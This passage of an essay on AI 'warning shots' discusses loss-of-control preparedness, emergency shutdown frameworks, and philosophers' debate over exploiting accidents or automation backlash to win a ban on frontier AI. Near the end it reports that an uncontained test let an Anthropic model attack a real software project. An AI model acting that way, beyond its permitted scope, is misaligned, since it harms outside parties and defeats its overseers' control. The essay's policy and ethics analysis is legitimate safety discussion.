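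Naam raises the more serious problem that tests may not resemble real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. But even if the true doubling time were twice METR's figure, horizons would grow about 15-fold in 28 months.

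The danger needn't double when AI's time horizon does. It might barely change for a year and then jump when AI can do its own research. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably reach that point in 2027, some responses would come too late. After an accident in December 2026, a treaty that took as long as the Chernobyl treaties would be ready in May 2027, one that took as long as the Montreal Protocol in April 2029, and one that took as long as the Pandemic Agreement in May 2030.

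However, a treaty is about the slowest response. The export controls of June 2026 took two frontier models out of use without a new law, and OpenAI paused its training without waiting for anyone. A country could order a temporary halt and negotiate while it lasted. The halt would not bind foreign rivals and might be short, since the June controls lasted only two weeks, but it might still stop the most dangerous work for long enough to help.

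Governments can also do much of the slow work before the accident, as they had done before Chernobyl with the IAEA's guidelines.

### What preparation consists of

Many people who make these objections still think a crisis could bring useful change if others had prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares, though pessimistic, say that clearer warnings would be "a lot more helpful if humanity starts preparing now". In the worked example, suppose that preparation raised the chance of a ban from 2% to 5% after a small accident and from 25% to 50% after a medium one. The total chance would rise from about 11% to about 17%, a large improvement, but waiting would still fail more than four times in five.

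Companies and governments could prepare by writing down in advance which events they would treat as warnings to slow down, and what they would then do. This would partly answer Gwern's objection, because people who had named an event in advance would find it harder to explain that event away. They would have to define the events carefully, since the sceptics in the forecasting study could reasonably argue about whether their strongest crux had happened.

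Someone also has to find out what happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) states that California's reporting law covers incidents in which developers lose control of a model, and that the European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a risk companies must assess and reduce. But Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing regulation doesn't cover how companies use models internally. The July breach began in an internal test. Developers would need to keep records that outsiders could check, and the United States and China would need investigators both trusted.

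Governments need a plan and the power to carry it out. In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the legal scholar Jon Truby calls for a UN-backed emergency framework that sets out warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. National laws could let officials stop a training run for a fixed period while investigators work. Negotiators could draft an international version now, and officials could rehearse it as they do for floods and epidemics.

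China's top authorities have also called for the country to prepare for emergencies caused by AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A Chinese AI safety framework now lists preventing loss of control among its principles and calls for more agreement on how to address the risk together. Chinese and American officials could compare their definitions of an emergency without either country having to slow down.

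The public would also need some preparation to recognise an accident for what it was. The campaigner who devised the hospital example had thought for years about what a machine that could hold a conversation would mean, and changed careers within months of seeing ChatGPT do it. ChatGPT might only have surprised someone without that background.

Preparation also has risks. People who expect a disaster may see signs of one in ordinary bugs, and if they exaggerate an ambiguous incident, fewer people will believe them about the next. Planning for a crisis can also become an excuse to wait for one. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

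People preparing for a crisis and people pressing for agreement today would do mostly the same work: explaining the danger, drafting rules and winning over officials. However, those preparing for a crisis might hold back demands that seem too extreme for now. That makes sense for a proposal with no chance today, but not for one that could pass, because in the worked example there is a 70% chance that nothing worse than a small accident happens before the point of no return.

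## Whether it is right to let a crisis happen

Someone who thinks only an accident will lead to a ban on dangerous AI research may wonder whether to keep preventing accidents. Some philosophers have seriously considered this question, and one of their arguments implies that certain safety measures make the final disaster worse.

### The climber who is bound to fall

In *AI safety: A climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Falling now would break a few bones, but the chalk would help her climb higher, where a fall could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

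They argue that some AI safety measures are like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

- AI is certain to fail badly at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

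If all four are true, people shouldn't take those safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't make the next scalpel more dangerous. It applies more plausibly to training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique Sterri and Skjelbred discuss in *Automation and Its Discontents*. This training makes models better behaved, but it has arguably also made them useful enough to sell, which helps pay for more powerful ones.

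Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and readers who dislike the conclusion have to decide which premise to reject. They leave the policy question open, writing that the argument could support a ban on some AI research, restrictions on hardware or a move away from some kinds of safety work, depending on how seriously people take it.

An optimist who rejects the first premise must expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Making accidents rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait gives AI more time to become powerful. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety will improve fast enough. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also takes great precision, which destruction doesn't require. And even if AI helps with safety, the danger will sometimes outpace it for a while.

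These reasons suggest that a failure is likely in the long run, though not certain, and the argument doesn't depend on certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure would prevent an early failure that would kill 10,000 people, but AI would then become powerful enough for a later failure to kill a million. On average, the measure saves lives only if the chance of the later failure is below 1%.

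However, this calculation assumes that the early failure would remove the danger of the later one. A fall ends the climb, but AI companies could carry on after an accident that killed 10,000 people. The later failure might then happen anyway, in which case the safety measure would have saved 10,000 lives by preventing the accident.

The paper illustrates this problem with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you cared only about keeping the first successful attack small, you would let the village be destroyed, which is absurd. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that the village's destruction might lead the town to improve its security. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and may become dangerous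 sooner, though they accept that this complicates the overall effect of safety measures.

The argument therefore depends on whether a small disaster makes a larger one less likely. It might not, if people ignore small disasters and act only after big ones. In that case, safety measures that delay the first disaster and make it worse could even help, because a worse disaster might lead people to stop developing AI permanently. Cappelen and colleagues call this idea somewhat naive but admit that they have no knock-down argument against it.

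Some measures also limit the damage from a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them if she fell, and the paper grants that they might be a great idea. A reliable way to shut down an AI system could work similarly. A reader on LessWrong also objected that many safety advocates mainly want a pause, which would stop the climber where she is.

### Using accidents to win a ban

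*AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein, describes how a small disaster might prevent a larger one. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

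Cappelen and colleagues conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because it can make a ban less likely. They recommend "accident leveraging", working to raise the chance that an accident or near accident leads to a ban on potentially dangerous research. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. A given accident might barely affect the chance of a ban, and preventing it would spare the people it would have hurt.

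Their critics have sometimes read them as recommending more than this, so it helps to separate what they recommend from what they only describe:

| Action | Their position |
|---|---|
| Use an accident to press for a ban | They recommend it |
| Hold the whole AI industry responsible, not just a few bad companies | They recommend it |
| Make companies pay for accidents afterwards, instead of licensing models beforehand | They say supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer this, and that it is less likely to prevent accidents |
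| Knowingly let a preventable accident happen | They say their strategy does not support this |
| Cause an accident | They say their strategy does not support this |
| Fake an accident | They mention that it might lead to a ban, but do not recommend it |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made the denials about causing and allowing accidents in a later reply to critics. The preference for liability over licensing is the hardest position to reconcile with those denials, because part of liability's appeal here is that more accidents would happen under it. One better argument for liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to be careful, although no company could pay for a catastrophe.

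If only the number of deaths mattered, the case for letting the city burn would look overwhelming. Suppose that 100,000 people live there and that AI will kill all 8 billion people unless it is banned. Letting the city burn would save lives on average if it raised the chance of a ban by more than one in 80,000. The same reasoning could justify almost any atrocity. But nobody can estimate such a small change, or even be sure that the accident would make a ban more likely. It might instead make governments race harder, as Sputnik did.

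### Allowing harm and intending it

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban. The accidents would harm people, but they might not lead to a ban, and humanity might turn out not to have needed one.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their strategy is about what people do after an accident. They accept that it may make accidents more likely, because resources spent on exploiting accidents can't be spent on preventing them. But they argue that if this counts as allowing accidents, everyone allows them all the time, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them. They think allowing an accident matters morally mainly when others would ordinarily expect you to help and you know you could have prevented it.

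This is a good defence of a campaigner who spends the day drafting a law instead of testing models. It doesn't excuse an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw and keeps quiet, because finding flaws is the engineer's job. It also doesn't clearly excuse an official who chooses weak safety rules, because the public expects officials to prevent accidents in general, even if they can rarely foresee a particular one. An official who repealed a safety rule hoping for an accident would be closer to causing harm than to allowing it, like the villager who takes down the stop sign.

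An official's reasons may matter too. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who fears that AI could destroy humanity but knows that no party could pass a ban. The regulator thinks an accident would change that, so she enforces safety rules loosely. Vredenburgh objects that this treats the victims merely as a means of helping other people.

A regulator who enforced the rules just as loosely to help the economy grow might cause the same accident, but would not be using anyone in this way. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm you foresee as a side effect of something good can be permissible, even if aiming at that harm would be wrong. The harm must also be proportionate to the good, so the second regulator could still be reckless. The difference in their aims would show if no accident happened, since the regulator who wanted growth would be relieved and the one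 who wanted a ban would have to keep waiting for an accident.

Vredenburgh thinks humanity's survival depends largely on luck, because regulators who respect the rule against using people can't aim for an accident of the right size. Cappelen and colleagues replied to other parts of her paper but not to this objection. They could say that someone who campaigns after an accident they didn't cause hasn't used the victims. That seems right, and victims' families often campaign for new laws themselves. But that reply wouldn't justify choosing weaker rules in the hope of an accident.

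People who judge actions only by their results won't accept the distinction between intending and foreseeing. They would still have to show that the accident would do more good than harm, and that no less harmful method would work. Vredenburgh gives a reason to doubt that careful reflection would be enough. Each new AI model adds only a little risk, so a government that considers one model at a time may never see enough danger to stop development. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes the next harder to prevent, and a government should take that into account. The total risk will eventually exceed any reasonable limit, even if nobody can say exactly when. They agree that politicians may find this hard to act on, but their reply suggests that a government could have good grounds for a ban before anyone was hurt.

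### Letting automation provoke a backlash

Sterri and Skjelbred agree that humanity may need a ban, and they suggest using unemployment to win one. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, the workers would be angry, and labour movements might be better at organising across borders than a small elite of AI safety experts. Small businesses that expected to fail might join them. Together they could demand an international ban on frontier AI research to protect their livelihoods, and the ban would also protect humanity from AI too powerful to control.

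The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappeared gradually, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." In the short run, supporters might therefore have to back policies that speed up automation and oppose ones that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

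They call the plan ethically dubious but think it is less dubious than exploiting accidents. Society normally lets companies replace workers with machines, as long as they give proper notice, because automation makes nearly everyone better off in the long run. That justification fits this plan badly, because the plan's supporters would want to stop AI before it delivered much of that benefit and would meanwhile oppose payments to people who had lost their jobs.

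Sterri and Skjelbred also admit several dangers:

- Some unemployed experts might become willing to help carry out attacks using AI.
- Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree. (Far-right parties have gained after financial crises, though not in the same way after ordinary recessions.)
- Political instability could raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.
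- A ban led by workers might also stop research into making AI safe.

AI might become dangerous before it replaces enough workers to cause a backlash. One reply is that companies need to sell products to keep attracting investment, so rapid automation may well come before that danger.

Cappelen and colleagues found the idea interesting but doubted it would work. They knew of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. Their best counterexample was New Jersey, where an old law that they attribute to worries about automation still stops drivers from pumping their own petrol. They also pointed out that angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy, and that any country without a ban could expect faster growth. Fast automation would also make people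 rely on AI sooner, which would make a ban harder, though they weren't sure whether this would outweigh the stronger public support for one.

### Would the plan survive being known?

Sterri and Skjelbred make a practical point that applies to both strategies. It is hard to argue convincingly for safety by citing an accident you did nothing to prevent. You might be right about what the accident shows, but people would have less reason to believe you. Workers would be just as suspicious of an ally who had helped automate their jobs.

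Sterri and Skjelbred's solution is for some people in the AI safety community to speed up automation while others form alliances with unions. They leave open whether anyone could organise this secretly, and the plan would fail if the public found out. They also simplify by treating the community as almost a single agent, but a real community would include people who refused to take part or told a journalist. And because they published the plan in a philosophy journal, union officials can read it.

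Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while it stays secret. Some legitimate work needs secrecy. A safety inspector, for example, might keep the date of a visit secret but can openly defend the policy of surprise visits. So Kant's test should apply to the general policy and the reasons for it, not to every detail.

Letting a preventable accident happen fails this test. The victims could never accept the reason for it, and AI companies could blame it on the people who let it happen. Faking an accident fails even more clearly because it works only if people believe a lie. If they discovered the lie, they might also dismiss the next real warning. A liability law could pass if its supporters argued that it would make companies careful, but not if they had to say they wanted more accidents.

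Campaigners can be justified in using an accident that nobody wanted, because they can say in advance, "We are trying to prevent this, but if it happens, here is the law we will propose." Announcing the plan might even help, because people would know the law wasn't improvised in a panic.

### An old dispute about reform

Sterri and Skjelbred compare accident leveraging to a dispute that has divided many social movements. Some socialists opposed better wages and welfare because they feared that comfortable workers wouldn't want a revolution. Civil rights activists have worried that gradual reforms would cost their movement its momentum. Some campaigners who want to abolish animal farming oppose larger cages because they might make people feel better about eating eggs. All three groups see reform roughly as the philosophers see the climber's chalk.

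History doesn't show that reform generally delays deeper change. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, so the first law at least didn't prevent the second. The Montreal Protocol also began with modest limits on CFCs, which countries later tightened. Refusing to cooperate with reformers can go badly wrong. In the early 1930s the German Communists treated the Social Democrats as their main enemy, and many expected a Nazi government to collapse quickly and open the way to revolution. Hitler crushed both parties within months of taking power.

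We can't be sure from these examples what would happen with AI, where a reform that made the technology more profitable might strengthen the companies that oppose a ban. The cases also differ morally. Workers who reject a pay offer and stay on strike choose to accept the hardship themselves, but the people in the burning city would have no such choice. They would be more like the hens, which stay in smaller cages for the sake of a campaign they had no say in.

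### What people can do without wanting an accident

Holly Elmore, the PauseAI US campaigner who gave the hospital example, thinks even hoping for a disaster is callous. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Elmore argues that this hope also distracts people from preventing a disaster. A commenter suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which can open without an accident.

The same commenter recommended keeping policy proposals ready for such a moment. This is permissible because it doesn't make an accident more likely, and the proposals could be useful even if no accident happens. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* adds that people who decide in advance how they will respond are less likely to be swayed by panic or self-interest.

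Publishing real incidents is also permissible, and the company responsible usually has a duty to do it. It lets people learn from actual harm or near misses. But those who publish incidents may be tempted to exaggerate them. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes that some people think researchers have already overstated signs of misbehaviour in AI models, perhaps without meaning to, because those researchers believe the danger is great. Exaggerating an incident is much less serious than inventing one, but it misleads people for the same purpose.

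Controlled demonstrations are permissible too, but they can look exactly like fake accidents, so researchers have to tell people that they are tests. Researchers also have to contain them. A test in July was not contained, and an Anthropic model attacked a real software project.
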